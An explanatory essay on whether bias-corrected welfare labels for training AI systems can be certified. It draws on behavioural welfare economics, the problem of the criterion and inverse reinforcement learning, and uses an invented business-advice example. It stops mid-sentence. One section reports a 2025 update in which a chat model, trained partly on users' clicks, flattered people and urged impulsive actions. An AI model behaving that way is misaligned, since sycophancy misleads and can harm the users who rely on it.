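# Whether any criterion can certify a welfare label as bias-corrected

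## What a bias-corrected welfare label claims to be

A welfare label is a recorded judgement that one option or answer serves a person better than another, which developers use to train or evaluate an AI system. Most of these judgements come from people, either paid raters who compare two answers or ordinary users who click a thumbs-up. People can misjudge what is good for them, so some researchers replace the raw judgement with one from a better-informed person, or from the same person at a later date. The result is a bias-corrected label, which these researchers describe as free of the errors that distort ordinary ratings. The open question is what could show that such a label tracks the person's interests, or welfare, meaning whatever in fact makes their life go better for them. Economists who study consumer choice faced this question well before AI developers did, and the idea of correcting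 for bias comes largely from them.

### How ratings train a model

The usual technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it in three steps. Developers first train a language model to answer users' questions. They then collect people's comparisons of its answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score highly on the reward model. On a typical form, the rater compares answers A and B by choosing one of five replies, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with a tie in the middle. Developers commonly reduce the reply to a binary signal before training, which discards the strength of the preference.

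Many reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry formula, in which r stands for the score of an answer:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If raters pick answer A over answer B three times in four, the fitted gap between their scores is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. Comparisons can reveal only such gaps, as a statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), states explicitly. Two dreadful answers can therefore have the same gap as two excellent ones. Lambert writes that the "chosen" answer in a training set need only be better than the alternatives shown.

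### Why a rating can differ from what serves the rater

Lambert lists several biases that raters bring without being asked, including preferences for longer answers, certain openings and agreement with their own stated beliefs. These biases pass easily into the finished model. In a well-documented case from April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, after adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to its training signals. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Some expert testers had thought it felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it before release seemed to like it, so OpenAI went ahead. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI suspects the clicks contributed,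 along with several other changes. Users' ratings had diverged from OpenAI's own view of what served those users, which is also a judgement.

Timing is a second problem. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) argue that current methods rest on the assumption that what people prefer in the moment is a good proxy for what benefits them over the years. They cite a year-long study of cancer specialists using AI, which found early productivity gains alongside a gradual loss of expertise. A rating at the end of a session could hardly capture that loss. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) similarly criticises single-session labels for favouring answers that soothe the user and keep the conversation smooth.

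A frame is a feature of the situation in which a person chooses or rates that can change their answer but supposedly makes no difference to what is good for them. The wording of a question and the order of the options are standard examples. The rater's condition during a labelling session may be another, and *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes an audit for it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) go further in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* and doubt that every rating has a preference behind it, since decades of survey research show that people answer questions on which they have no opinion.

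None of this makes any particular rating wrong. A mistake here means a choice or rating that departs from the person's interests because of a failure of belief, attention, reasoning or self-control. Someone who calls a rating a mistake is therefore making a claim about the person's interests as well as their psychology.

### Where the idea of correction comes from

Standard welfare economics infers what is good for people from what they choose, assuming that they choose what is best for them and that the way options are framed does not affect their choices. Behavioural economists have collected a great deal of evidence against both assumptions. Behavioural welfare economists still try to evaluate policies despite this evidence, often by estimating what people would choose without a given error.

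Rees-Jones (2024), in *Behavioral Incentive Compatibility and Empirically Informed Welfare Analysis*, teaches the method using sales tax in the United States. Price tags in American shops usually leave out the tax, which is added at the till. Chetty, Looney and Kroft found that shoppers cut their purchases less in response to such a tax than to an equal rise in the price on the tag. They assumed that shoppers process the posted price correctly, so they used responses to posted prices to measure what the goods are worth to people, and responses to the tax only to predict what people buy.

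A criterion is a rule for deciding which judgements count as free of mistakes. Their criterion was to trust responses to posted prices. A reference condition is the condition of judgement that counts as unbiased under a criterion and serves as the standard for other judgements. Their reference condition was shopping with the relevant cost printed on the tag.

When no such data exist, economists have to find the unbiased choice some other way. Bernheim and Taubinsky (2018), in *Behavioral Public Economics*, describe four methods. Researchers can present the decision again in a clearer form, extrapolate from other choices with a mathematical model, look at similar people who seem to avoid the error, or use evidence other than choices, such as reports of happiness. Using expert raters in AI training resembles looking at similar people, which has a known problem. Experts may have different tastes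 or make errors of their own. Bernheim and Taubinsky note, for example, that medical training may make doctors prone to hypochondria. Asking the same rater again later is closest to presenting the decision again. In *RLHS* (2025), participants rated once and then again after receiving information about outcomes.

These corrections can yield fairly exact numbers. Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky combined household purchase records with a survey of nutrition knowledge and self-control, and estimated that the best nationwide US tax on sugary drinks would be between 1 and 2.1 cents per ounce. The estimate depends on counting gaps in knowledge and self-control as errors. That seems fair for ignorance of nutrition. But when someone knows exactly what soda does and drinks it anyway, it is harder to say whether their self-control has failed or they simply like soda.

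The concept of a frame raises the same difficulty. Bernheim and Taubinsky imagine a man called Norman who orders lunch for a meeting a week ahead. His order may depend on whether he places it at 1pm, just after eating, or at 4pm, when he is hungry. If Norman cares only about the food, the hour is a frame, and at least one of his orders must be biased if he has a single stable preference. If he also cares about which food he orders at which hour, there is no frame and perhaps no bias. The analyst cannot tell from Norman's choices alone which description is correct, and so has to decide what he cares about before sorting his choices into good and bad ones.

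### An example: the business advice

This example and its scores are invented. Someone asks an AI assistant whether to leave a job and start a business. Answer A encourages the plan, Answer B stresses the risks, and Answer C is evasive. The person always rates C below A and B. The person compares A with B three times, on a scale from −2 (B much better) to +2 (A much better).

| When the person rates | What the person has learned | Score for A minus B |
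|---|---|---|
| At once | Nothing beyond the answers | +2 |
| After seeing failure statistics | How often new businesses fail | −1 |
| A year later | The business has failed, and the person is glad to have tried | +1 |

A developer who trusts informed judgement will train the assistant towards B, while one who trusts hindsight will train it towards A. Both could describe their label as corrected for bias and cite the other's as an example of the bias. Once the developer reduces the scores to a binary signal, +2 and +1 become the same label, so correcting by hindsight leaves the training data unchanged. All three conditions agree about C, but that doesn't help a developer choose between A and B.

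### Three claims behind the word "corrected"

A developer who calls a label bias-corrected may be making any of three claims, and they need quite different support.

**The label corrects a false belief about means to a fixed goal.** Suppose the person wants to earn more in five years than the present job would pay, and thinks that most people who start a business achieve this. If that belief is false and explains the +2, then a label based on the −1 corrects a specific error. In Bernheim and Taubinsky's formal version, a person choosing an action x tries to maximise u(g(x)), where g maps each action to the outcomes that matter to the person and u is the person's own ranking of those outcomes. Errors about g are errors about how the world works, and an outsider can often check them. Opinions about which outcomes are worth having belong to u, and Bernheim and Taubinsky defer to the person on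 those.

They count a choice as a mistake only if the person would choose differently in some other setting and the original choice rested on a misunderstanding of the options that is absent in that other setting. This is narrower than the definition of a mistake above because it doesn't refer to interests.

To certify a label on these terms, the developer would need to know the person's goal and show that it stayed the same between the two ratings, that the belief was false, and that correcting it changed the rating. In the business case, the developer might ask the person to guess the failure rate before revealing it. If the person guesses correctly and still moves from +2 to −1, the change didn't come from correcting a false belief about that rate. The page of failures may have frightened them or made them care more about security. The statistics may also describe new businesses in general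 but fit this one badly.

**The label reports a judgement under better conditions.** It records what the person thinks when they are calmer or have more facts or time. The developer does not need to identify any particular false belief. This reading relies on the distinction between a person's actual and informed preferences, which Harsanyi draws in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*.

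Researchers can easily check from a log that the person opened the statistics, and use a short quiz to check that they understood them. It is harder to certify that the person's choice is "better", because that requires a standard, and any standard can also be challenged. Bernheim and Taubinsky complain that researchers do not always justify the superiority of supposedly debiased choices as carefully as they should. One common procedure points out inconsistencies in people's choices and asks them to reconsider. People may then make their answers consistent to please the experimenter, even when both original answers were reasonable.

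A small study of real AI users shows that such revisions can be mixed. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) had eight people rate AI answers in everyday use and rate them again an average of about 44 hours later, for 71 paired evaluations. Of the 40 trust ratings that changed, 32 went down. The evidence for a general fall in trust is thin (p = 0.045, with five qualities tested and no apparent correction for multiple tests), but the reasons people gave in interviews are more informative than the averages. One participant had passed on a chatbot's account of a workplace policy to colleagues and then learned that the policy had been repealed, so the earlier belief was false and could be checked. Another became warier of the chatbot's praise partly because the study's repeated surveys drew attention to it. We cannot tell from the ratings whether the second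 participant was now judging under better conditions or only more suspicious ones, and the researchers sensibly built their system so that it does not decide which rating is correct.

**The label states what is good for the person.** This is the most ambitious claim, and probably what most people would take "corrected for bias" to mean. It does not follow from the other two, because someone can have every relevant fact about how to reach a goal that is not worth reaching, and can judge badly even when calm. To certify it, a developer would need a reason to think that judgements made in the reference condition match the person's interests. In the business case, the developer would have to settle whether a year of effort, a financial loss and the satisfaction of having tried add up to a better life than the secure job would have given, and theories of well-being differ on how much each of those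 things counts.

Researchers who work on AI training seldom state what they take to be good for people. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most do not define values and use "preferences" in their place. Denton and colleagues, by contrast, organise their discussion of long-term harm around four facets of well-being: cognitive capacity, social health, emotional life, and identity and agency. That list commits them to a view of what matters, and a reader can disagree with it. Rees-Jones describes choosing a welfare criterion in economics as codifying the researcher's moral values. On his account, a researcher who calls behaviour an error ideally needs a plausible story about why people would go wrong, evidence that they do, and a rationale for giving the influence behind the behaviour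 no weight in assessing welfare. More data will help with the first two, but it is much less clear that data can supply the rationale.

### Evidence and certification

Certifying a label means giving a reason to trust it as a guide to interests without already assuming that the label is right. The reason does not have to be proof. The sales tax case offers a good reason, because a dollar of tax leaves the shopper exactly as much poorer as a dollar on the price tag, and anyone can see this without first deciding which purchases were correct.

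Offering evidence for a label is easier than certifying it. An observation is evidence for a label if it is more likely when the label is right than when it is wrong. OpenAI remarks that a thumbs-down "usually means something went wrong", which is a reasonable use of it as evidence. But to judge how likely an observation is in each case, we need some view of how correct labels relate to what we observe, and the observation itself does not provide that view.

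Ghafouri and colleagues treat stable answers across repeated questions as a sign of a genuine preference. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The choice of raters therefore matters a great deal, but the flips don't show that the new verdicts are right. Ghafouri and colleagues themselves describe how consistent answers can still mislead. A rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will give the same answers every week while answering a different question from the one the developer asked.

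The +1 in the business case is in a similar position. The person's gladness is some evidence that A was the better answer, since people are often glad of choices that served them well, but people who have made their peace with a loss are often glad too. To certify the +1, a developer needs a reason other than the gladness itself to think that this person is glad because the choice served them well.

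## The circularity in judging which preferences are mistakes

A developer who looks for a reason to trust one rating over another can easily end up going in a circle. Writing about welfare economics in 2016, Bernheim describes how this happens there. Economists identify mistakes by looking for choices that conflict with a person's true preferences, and they work out the true preferences from the choices that are not mistakes. The same can happen with ratings, and the argument that it must happen has four premises:

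1. Anyone who calls a judgement mistaken needs a standard that the judgement fails to meet.
2. The standard is either the person's own judgement in some other condition, or an account of the person's interests that does not depend on what the person judges.
3. Anyone who appeals to the person's judgement in another condition needs a reason to trust that condition more.
4. That reason rests, in turn, either on a further judgement by the person or on an independent account of interests.

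If all four hold, a developer cannot certify a corrected label just by collecting more judgements. The developer will argue in a circle, appeal to one condition after another without end, stop at some condition without giving a reason, or rely on an account of what is good for people.

In the business case, suppose a developer dismisses the immediate score of +2 because the person had not yet seen the failure statistics. If someone asks why the later −1 deserves more trust, the developer may reply that informed people judge better. That reply needs a measure of good judgment. If the measure is what people think a year later, the standard becomes the hindsight score of +1, which favours the other answer. If the developer means that informed people more often choose what is good for them, the reply relies on a claim about people's interests, which the developer had hoped to learn about from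 the ratings.

This doesn't imply that all ratings are equally good. People may make mistakes constantly, even if nobody can identify a particular mistake without assuming something.

### How well the premises hold

It is hard to see how a judgement could be mistaken without a standard. Inconsistent judgements show a mistake only if the person has a single stable ranking that the judgements are meant to reflect. The person in the business case compared the same two answers three times and gave three different scores. If they have such a ranking, at least one score is wrong, though a developer might not know which. Bernheim doubts that people usually have one. He thinks they weigh up the different sides of their experience only when they have to make a choice or answer a question, and that the weights can shift with whatever is salient at the time. If so, two conflicting judgements can both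 be sincere and well informed.

On these grounds, Bernheim criticises the sales tax study by Chetty, Looney and Kroft, which treated shoppers' weaker response to a tax added at the till as an error. Their survey found that shoppers knew about the tax. Bernheim suggests that a price tag including the tax may make people dwell on handing money to the government, and he concludes that the researchers asserted a misunderstanding without proving it. This seems a little harsh, since a dollar costs the shopper the same wherever it appears, and most developers have much less evidence. But the equal cost shows only that the two responses are inconsistent, not which one is the error.

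The claim that there are only two kinds of standard is less secure. Expert opinion fits within the two, because an expert's rating stands in either for what the person would say if they knew more or for the expert's own view of what is good for people. Facts are a more serious candidate for a third kind. In one of Bernheim's examples, Norma must choose between a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears. She picks the yellow box because she misremembers it as containing bananas, which she likes better than apples. Opening the box would show that her belief is false, but her choice may still be right, because she may also like pears better than apples. To find out, somebody has to ask what she would choose after looking inside, and her answer is again her own judgement in another condition.

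One could also trust a condition without giving a reason. People trust their eyesight in daylight without first proving that daylight is good for seeing, and perhaps they can trust a calm, considered judgement in the same way. That seems reasonable when people have no grounds to doubt the judgement, but it doesn't help them choose between two conditions that both seem trustworthy, such as the informed rating and the hindsight rating.

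The last premise looks the most doubtful. We can trust Norma's choice after she looks inside the boxes because she now knows what they contain. This reason doesn't rely on another judgement of hers or on a theory of the good life, apart from the assumption that she cares about the fruit and not the boxes. So the argument fails for errors like Norma's. How far it fails in other cases depends on how safely a developer can assume what the person cares about.

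### The problem of the criterion

Philosophers have discussed a similar circle since antiquity as "the problem of the criterion". The sceptic Sextus Empiricus argued that people need a criterion to tell truth from falsehood, but cannot know that a criterion is good unless they can already tell the two apart. In the twentieth century, Roderick Chisholm restated the problem as two questions, "What do we know?" and "How do we know it?", each of which seems to need an answer to the other. He described three responses, and a developer of welfare labels could try any of them.

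A particularist starts from clear cases and looks for a rule that fits them. The AI user who relied on a chatbot's account of a repealed workplace policy clearly made a mistake. But clear cases tend to be factual ones, and several rules fit them equally well. "Trust the informed rating" and "trust the later rating" both give the right result for the repealed policy, but they give different results for the business advice. Chisholm favoured particularism, though he admitted that it begs the question against the alternatives.

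A methodist, in Chisholm's sense, starts from a rule and accepts whatever follows. If the rule is to trust full information, and reading a page of business failures frightens someone out of a venture they would have loved, the methodist has to accept the frightened person's rating as correct. That position is consistent, but a developer who starts from hindsight can be just as consistent, and neither has given the other a reason to switch.

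A sceptic suspends judgement about which preferences are mistakes. Gebreegziabher and colleagues come close to this by storing a user's earlier and later ratings without deciding which is correct. That is sensible for a research tool, but an AI assistant has to give some answer. A developer who trains on uncorrected immediate ratings is in practice using them as the reference condition.

### The problem in numbers

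A small formula makes the difficulty precise. Let r_f be the score a person gives in frame f, let w be the score that would match the person's interests, and let b_f be the bias that the frame adds:

r_f = w + b_f

The three scores in the business case give three equations, but there are four unknowns, which are w and one bias for each condition. A developer can add any number c to w, subtract c from every bias, and predict the same scores, because (w + c) + (b_f − c) = w + b_f. The scores therefore identify only the differences between the biases. The immediate bias is 3 points higher than the informed bias and 1 point higher than the hindsight bias, whatever w is.

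To get a value for w, the developer has to add an assumption, usually that one of the biases is zero, and that assumption serves as the criterion.

| Assumption | w (A minus B) | Immediate bias | Informed bias | Hindsight bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The immediate score has no bias | +2 | 0 | −3 | −1 |
| The informed score has no bias | −1 | +3 | 0 | +2 |
| The hindsight score has no bias | +1 | +1 | −2 | 0 |
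| The three biases average zero | +0.67 | +1.33 | −1.67 | +0.33 |

Every row fits the scores perfectly, so no test of fit can distinguish between them. Averaging also relies on a criterion, the assumption that the errors cancel out. If the person repeated each rating a thousand times, the developer would know each r_f more exactly but would learn nothing more about w. Adding a new frame wouldn't help either, because it adds an unknown along with the equation.

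A developer can sometimes measure a bias without first deciding what welfare is. Suppose that raters tend to favour whichever answer comes first. The developer can show them the same answer twice, labelled A and B. Identical answers must serve the person equally well on any view of welfare, so w is zero, and an average score of +0.5 directly measures the bias. If the bias is the same for other pairs, the developer can subtract it from their scores too. I know of no similar test for the failure statistics. A person may be indifferent between two identical answers both before and after reading the statistics, but the developer still won't know whether reading them distorts the comparison between encouragement and caution.

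Economists who estimate preferences from behaviour face a related problem. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) explain that even if people always pursue their goals rationally, many different reward functions (numerical descriptions of what someone wants) can account for the same behaviour. Researchers choose among them by fixing some value in advance. In a study of people who read fiction in instalments, Lee and colleagues set the value of giving up on a story to zero and measured the appeal of reading on against that. Such a choice is sometimes harmless, but Rawat and Rust warn that reward functions that explain present behaviour equally well can predict different behaviour once the environment changes. In the business case the choice matters immediately, because it determines which answer the assistant learns to give.

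Colostomies are a real example of the same problem. Most people think a colostomy would make them extremely unhappy, but patients who have had one report being about as happy as everyone else. If the patients' reports are unbiased, other people's fears are exaggerated. Bernheim thinks this is probably wrong, since patients are often willing to pay large sums to reverse the operation, and he suspects that they are rating their happiness against a new idea of normal. His explanation is plausible, but it treats what patients would pay as a better guide to their welfare than what they report. Someone who trusts the reports could answer that patients overestimate how much a reversal would help them.

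### Separating what people want from how they go wrong

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that replacing this simple formula with a richer model of behaviour does not help by itself. They studied inverse reinforcement learning, where the aim is for a computer to infer what a person wants from what they do. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a "planner" p, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and lapses. The observed behaviour is p(R).

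Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function. The one-line proof is to choose a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the person wants. More observation cannot solve this, because they already assume an observer who knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation, hardly helps to separate preferences from mistakes. Some of the simplest explanations are absurd, such as that a person wants nothing and acts by rote, or wants only to do precisely what they do. They also show that any sensible explanation has a reversed version of about the same complexity. Someone who keeps buying soda may like soda and be good at getting what they like, or may hate it and reliably do the opposite of what would satisfy them. Because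 we do distinguish the two in everyday life, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", prior beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, which they did not learn from observation alone. They compare this to Hume's point that one cannot derive what ought to be from what is without an extra premise.

One objection is that this argument proves too much, because it would also apply to physics. Physicists explain events by combining the laws of nature with the initial state of the universe. They could in principle posit an empty initial state and a "law" that lists everything that happens, but nobody concludes that physics is hopeless. The objection weakens Armstrong and Mindermann's claim that sensible explanations are more complex than absurd ones, which they support mainly with qualitative arguments and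 label a conjecture. It does less to weaken the point about reversed twins. Physicists can often ignore the difference between two descriptions that predict the same events, but a developer has to choose between them if they imply opposite answers.

The competing explanations can also all be reasonable. Bernheim imagines a family of three who agree completely about how people choose: among the options that score high enough on one scale, u, they take the one that scores highest on another, s. The father thinks that u measures how good an option is and s how noticeable it is, so people pick the most noticeable option that is good enough. The mother thinks the reverse, that people pick the best of the options they notice. Their daughter thinks that people care about both scales and struggle to reconcile them. The parents might check which scale correlates with reported happiness, but Bernheim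 expects that both scales would, because attractive options tend to be noticeable.

Later researchers mostly accept that they must assume some link between preferences and behaviour, and study how accurate the assumption has to be. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, think no realistic model of this link will ever be completely free of error, and work out which errors the standard models can tolerate. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) gives a more hopeful result: under certain conditions, small errors in the model of human behaviour lead to only small errors in the inferred reward, so improving the model steadily improves the inference. This helps researchers who already have a nearly correct model of human error. They can tell how close they are in a simulation, because they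 chose the reward themselves, but with real people they need a criterion for judging this.

### Mistakes as misunderstandings

Bernheim tries to avoid the circularity by defining mistakes without mentioning true preferences. As in his later work with Taubinsky, a choice is a mistake only if the person misunderstood the options and would otherwise have chosen differently. The 2016 version also requires the misunderstanding to conflict with information available to the person. He calls judgements about ends direct, such as Norma's liking for apples over pears, and judgements about means indirect, such as her choice of box. In his view, behavioural economics gives reasons to doubt some indirect judgements but none to overrule direct ones.

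Bernheim's model case is an American visitor to Britain who looks left, sees nothing, and steps in front of a bus coming from the right. Bernheim would pull the visitor back, and expects to be thanked. He is a particularist here, in Chisholm's terms, because he starts with an obvious mistake and looks for what makes it one. The definition fits this case well. The visitor looked only one way, which is evidence of a misunderstanding, and may say afterwards, "I thought it was safe to cross." The same visitor waits for traffic when looking both ways, which is evidence of what they would have chosen had they understood. And they would not favour walking into the bus under any plausible condition of judgement, whether calm, informed or retrospective.

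Regret alone would not show that a choice was a mistake. If Norma opens the yellow box and says she wishes she had taken the apples, she may only have changed her mind, and Bernheim sees no reason to favour the later view automatically. She would identify the misunderstanding by saying she had forgotten about the pears.

Someone who drinks heavily may be able to state the risks accurately and still pour another glass. This person has no obvious misunderstanding, so the definition gives no reason to call the drink a mistake. That may be correct, since some people do value drinking more than the health they lose by it. But many people would hesitate to say so with confidence, and the definition is little help in deciding. The economists Lecouteux and Mitrouchev, who have examined the values behind welfare analysis, make a similar complaint about sugar, salt and alcohol.

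One of the two ways to stretch the definition to cover the drinker is to look for a hidden misunderstanding. Bernheim accepts that addiction is a problem, and in earlier work with Rangel he argued that addictive substances disrupt a brain system that learns which cues predict rewards, causing it to exaggerate the coming reward. That would make some addicted drinking a kind of forecasting error. But he insists that this evidence is specific to addiction and does not extend to every case in which people fail to follow their plans.

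The other way is to side with the drinker's plans. At a party, Norma drinks wine and says, "I wish I could get myself to stop drinking so much!" She might choose soda if she could commit herself beforehand. Economists often treat such advance choices as the true preference and the later ones as failures of self-control. Bernheim objects that one could equally say that people overthink their plans and are happiest when they live in the moment. He wonders whether economists favour the long view because they are successful workaholics who think everyone else should be more like them. Neither of Norma's choices need involve a false belief, so his definition of a mistake excludes neither. His approach then ranks options only where the remaining choices never conflict.

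The definition avoids the circle, but it rests on the premise that people are the best judges of what matters to them for its own sake, as Bernheim openly states. Someone who thinks that people can be wrong about what is worth wanting will not accept that premise. The analyst must also decide which features of a situation belong to the outcome and which merely affect the choice.

### Who decides what is relevant

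Lecouteux and Mitrouchev show how much depends on that last decision. They classify an option's properties by whether the person knows about them, whether they influence the choice, and whether they are relevant, meaning that they help determine which option is better for the person. In their example, a voter is considering a politician called Smith, who is bold, has a centrist programme, and uses a team of supporters to inflate his visibility on social media.

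| Property of Smith | Does the voter know of it? | Does it influence the vote? | Is it relevant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boldness | Yes | No | No |
| Centrist programme | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Visibility on social media | No | Yes | No |
| Manipulation of that visibility | No | No | Yes |

Smith's visibility influences the vote without being relevant. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev call such properties the context of a choice, which is roughly what economists usually mean by a frame. On this description, the voter lacks relevant information and is also influenced by Smith's visibility.

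Researchers can fill in two of the columns by asking what the voter knows about Smith and by varying Smith's visibility in an experiment to see whether votes change. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev stress that the relevance column, by contrast, represents the theorist's view, which the voter may not share. If he learned about the manipulation and regarded it as an acceptable campaign tactic, the last entry would change to "No", and he would have missed nothing that matters to him. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev ask theorists to state openly the values behind their decisions about relevance.

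In the business case, the statistics may have moved the score three points partly by informing the person and partly by frightening them. Most people would call the failure rate relevant, but the fear is harder to classify. One developer might treat it as a distortion, and another as a sign that this person would be miserable without a steady income. They could agree on every measurement and still disagree about how much of the three-point change is bias.

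The developer could ask the person what is relevant. Bernheim recommends something like this, and thinks it is easier than measuring well-being because people only have to say whether they care about something, not how much. Asking is probably the best option available, but the answer is still a judgement the person makes under particular conditions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's assessments of their own values can change with details as trivial as the order of the questions.

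### When everyone agrees on the goal

A practical developer may object that this problem is overstated, since we can know that the pedestrian wants to reach the other side alive without a theory of well-being. If nobody disputes the goal, facts about how to achieve it can show which judgement is mistaken, and the circularity does no harm.

This reply is right about a large class of cases. A study by Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi, which Bernheim describes, shows how exact it can be. One investment of $10 earns 6% a day, compounded for 15 days, and another pays $24 after 15 days. They are worth the same, apart from rounding, because 10 × 1.06^15 is about 24. Suppose, using invented prices, that someone who cares only about the money would pay up to $18 for the plainly described investment but only $12 for the compound-interest one, and fails a test on compound interest. This person has undervalued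 the compound-interest investment by $6 and would wrongly refuse it at $15. We can trust the $18 because the plain description requires no calculation, and we can check this without first deciding which price is right.

The researchers used pairs like this to evaluate a lesson in financial education. The lesson improved people's understanding of compound interest and, as hoped, raised their valuations of the complicated investments. But it did not improve their decisions overall. People had responded to the lesson's motivational rhetoric rather than its substance, so they raised their valuations indiscriminately. Judged only by a quiz and the direction of the change in valuations, the lesson would have seemed successful. The researchers could see the failure only because they could compare the valuations with an agreed standard, the plain payment.

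It would be useful if a developer could learn how people go wrong in cases like these and use that knowledge where the goal is unclear. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019) investigates this idea. In one version, a computer observes people in tasks where their goal is known, learns how they plan, and uses this to infer their goals in other tasks. This might help to distinguish between two people who finish a paper on the same day, one who wanted to finish sooner but underestimated the work, and another who wanted to finish later but overestimated it. Skalse and Abate report that the approach has met significant practical difficulties. It also depends on people making similar errors in both kinds of task, and Bernheim observes that behavioural theories often predict poorly in situations unlike those used to calibrate them.

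In the business case, agreeing on a goal may not settle which answer is right. Suppose the person says that only income matters. The present job will pay $60,000 a year, a successful business would pay $150,000 and a failed one would leave them earning $40,000. The person thinks the chance of success is 60%, but it is really 30%. (These figures are also invented.) Correcting the belief lowers the average income from the business from $106,000 to $73,000. The developer can establish this large error without trusting any of the three ratings. But $73,000 is still more than $60,000, so someone who cares only about the average should start the business, while someone who dreads ending up on $40,000 should keep the job. "Income" is too vague a goal to rank the two answers because it leaves out the person's attitude to risk. If the person also values independence, or simply having tried, the failure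 rate can't determine how much weight those values should get.

The developer can ask the person about those weights before and after they read the statistics. If the replies match and are precise enough to rank the answers, the developer can work out which answer serves the person's goal. If the replies differ, the developer again has to decide which one to believe.

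## Ranking options when choices conflict across frames

In 1981, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease likely to kill 600 people, and to choose between two health programmes. One group of 152 read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. 72% of them chose the sure programme. Another group of 155 read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of them chose the sure programme.

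Both groups faced the same options, since saving 200 people out of 600 means that 400 die. If the groups were otherwise alike, at least half of people would take the sure programme under one wording and the gamble under the other. They were deciding about strangers' lives, not their own welfare, but the problem clearly shows how a frame can reverse a choice. It is also hard to say which choice is the mistake, because both descriptions are accurate and there is no obvious misunderstanding.

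An analyst can respond by refusing to pick a correct frame, and ranking one option above another only where the person's choices agree.

### The unanimity relation

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, turn this idea into a formal criterion. They describe a choice situation as a pair (X, d), where X is the menu of options and d is the frame. G is the set of situations that the analyst accepts as a guide to the person's welfare. The unanimity relation, P*, is then:

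x P* y if and only if the person never chooses y in any situation (X, d) in G where X contains both x and y.

The person does not have to choose x in all these situations, because they may choose a third option. Choices can conflict across menus as well as frames. In one of Bernheim and Rangel's examples, someone takes strawberry jam whenever there is only one other flavour, but takes nothing when there are thirty. P* does not rank strawberry against taking nothing. Taking nothing may be best, since the person chose it from the full range, or strawberry may be best, since they chose it over every other flavour when the choice was less overwhelming.

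P* cannot be circular. Suppose x ranks above y, y above z, and z above x, and a person is offered all three. They cannot choose y while x is available, z while y is available, or x while z is available, so they would choose nothing. But Bernheim and Rangel assume that people always choose something from a menu, so no such circle can exist, and the same argument rules out longer ones. This matters because a circular ranking has no best option, and someone who followed it could keep moving to higher-ranked options only to return to where they started.

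The proof relies on knowing what the person would choose from the full menu. Suppose someone picks x from x and y, y from y and z, and z from x and z. If G contains only these pairs, P* runs in a circle. If G also includes the choice from all three, and the person picks x, then x and z become unranked and the circle disappears. Raters in AI training usually compare two answers at a time, so a developer who works out P* from their comparisons can't be sure it is free of circles. The developer could ask raters to choose from larger menus, or assume that each rater has a consistent ranking of all the answers within each frame. With that assumption, and the same menus in every frame, P* ranks x above y exactly when the rater prefers x to y in every frame.

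A criterion overrules a choice if it ranks another available option above the one the person chose. P* never does this to a choice in G. Neither does a criterion that ranks nothing, but Bernheim and Rangel prove that P* is the most discerning criterion with this property. If any other criterion ranks x above y and P* does not, then the person chose y in some situation in G where x was available, since otherwise P* would rank x above y too. The other criterion therefore overrules a choice that the analyst has accepted as a guide.

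In the business case, the person favours A both immediately and a year later, but favours B after seeing the failure statistics. They always rate the evasive answer C lowest. If they would choose the available answer they rate highest, P* ranks both A and B above C but leaves A and B unranked against each other. P* doesn't depend on the size of the scores, so a single frame with a score of −1 would leave A and B unranked even if a hundred other frames had scores of +2.

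P* is a guide to welfare if the person's choices match what is good for them in at least one frame, a fairly mild assumption that Naik and Reck (2024) state formally in *Intrapersonal Utility Comparisons as Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*. If the person chooses A over C in every frame, they also choose it in that one, so A must be the better answer. The developer does not need to know which frame it is, whereas someone who trusts only informed judgement, or only hindsight, has to pick the right frame.

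### Adding and deleting frames

Once the person has compared two options, adding frames can remove the ranking between them but can never create one, because each new frame is another chance to choose differently. Suppose the developer adds a fourth rating late at night, when the tired person prefers the evasive answer, C, because it requires nothing of them. P* then no longer ranks C below A or B, and none of the three answers is ranked against another. A developer who tests a label under two conditions will usually report more rankings than a more careful developer who tests it under twenty. But a ranking that holds across twenty varied conditions deserves more trust, because it is more likely that at least one of them is free of error.

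Asking the person which of their own ratings to trust does not by itself settle the conflict. Bernheim and Rangel point out that this "meta-choice" is just another choice situation, so including it in G can only remove rankings. To settle the conflict, the developer must also delete the rating that the person rejects, which gives the meta-choice a higher status than that rating. The developer could ask the person whether the meta-choice deserves that status, but would then need a reason to trust the answer.

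Deleting frames can restore a ranking. The business case has seven possible sets of ratings for the developer to keep:
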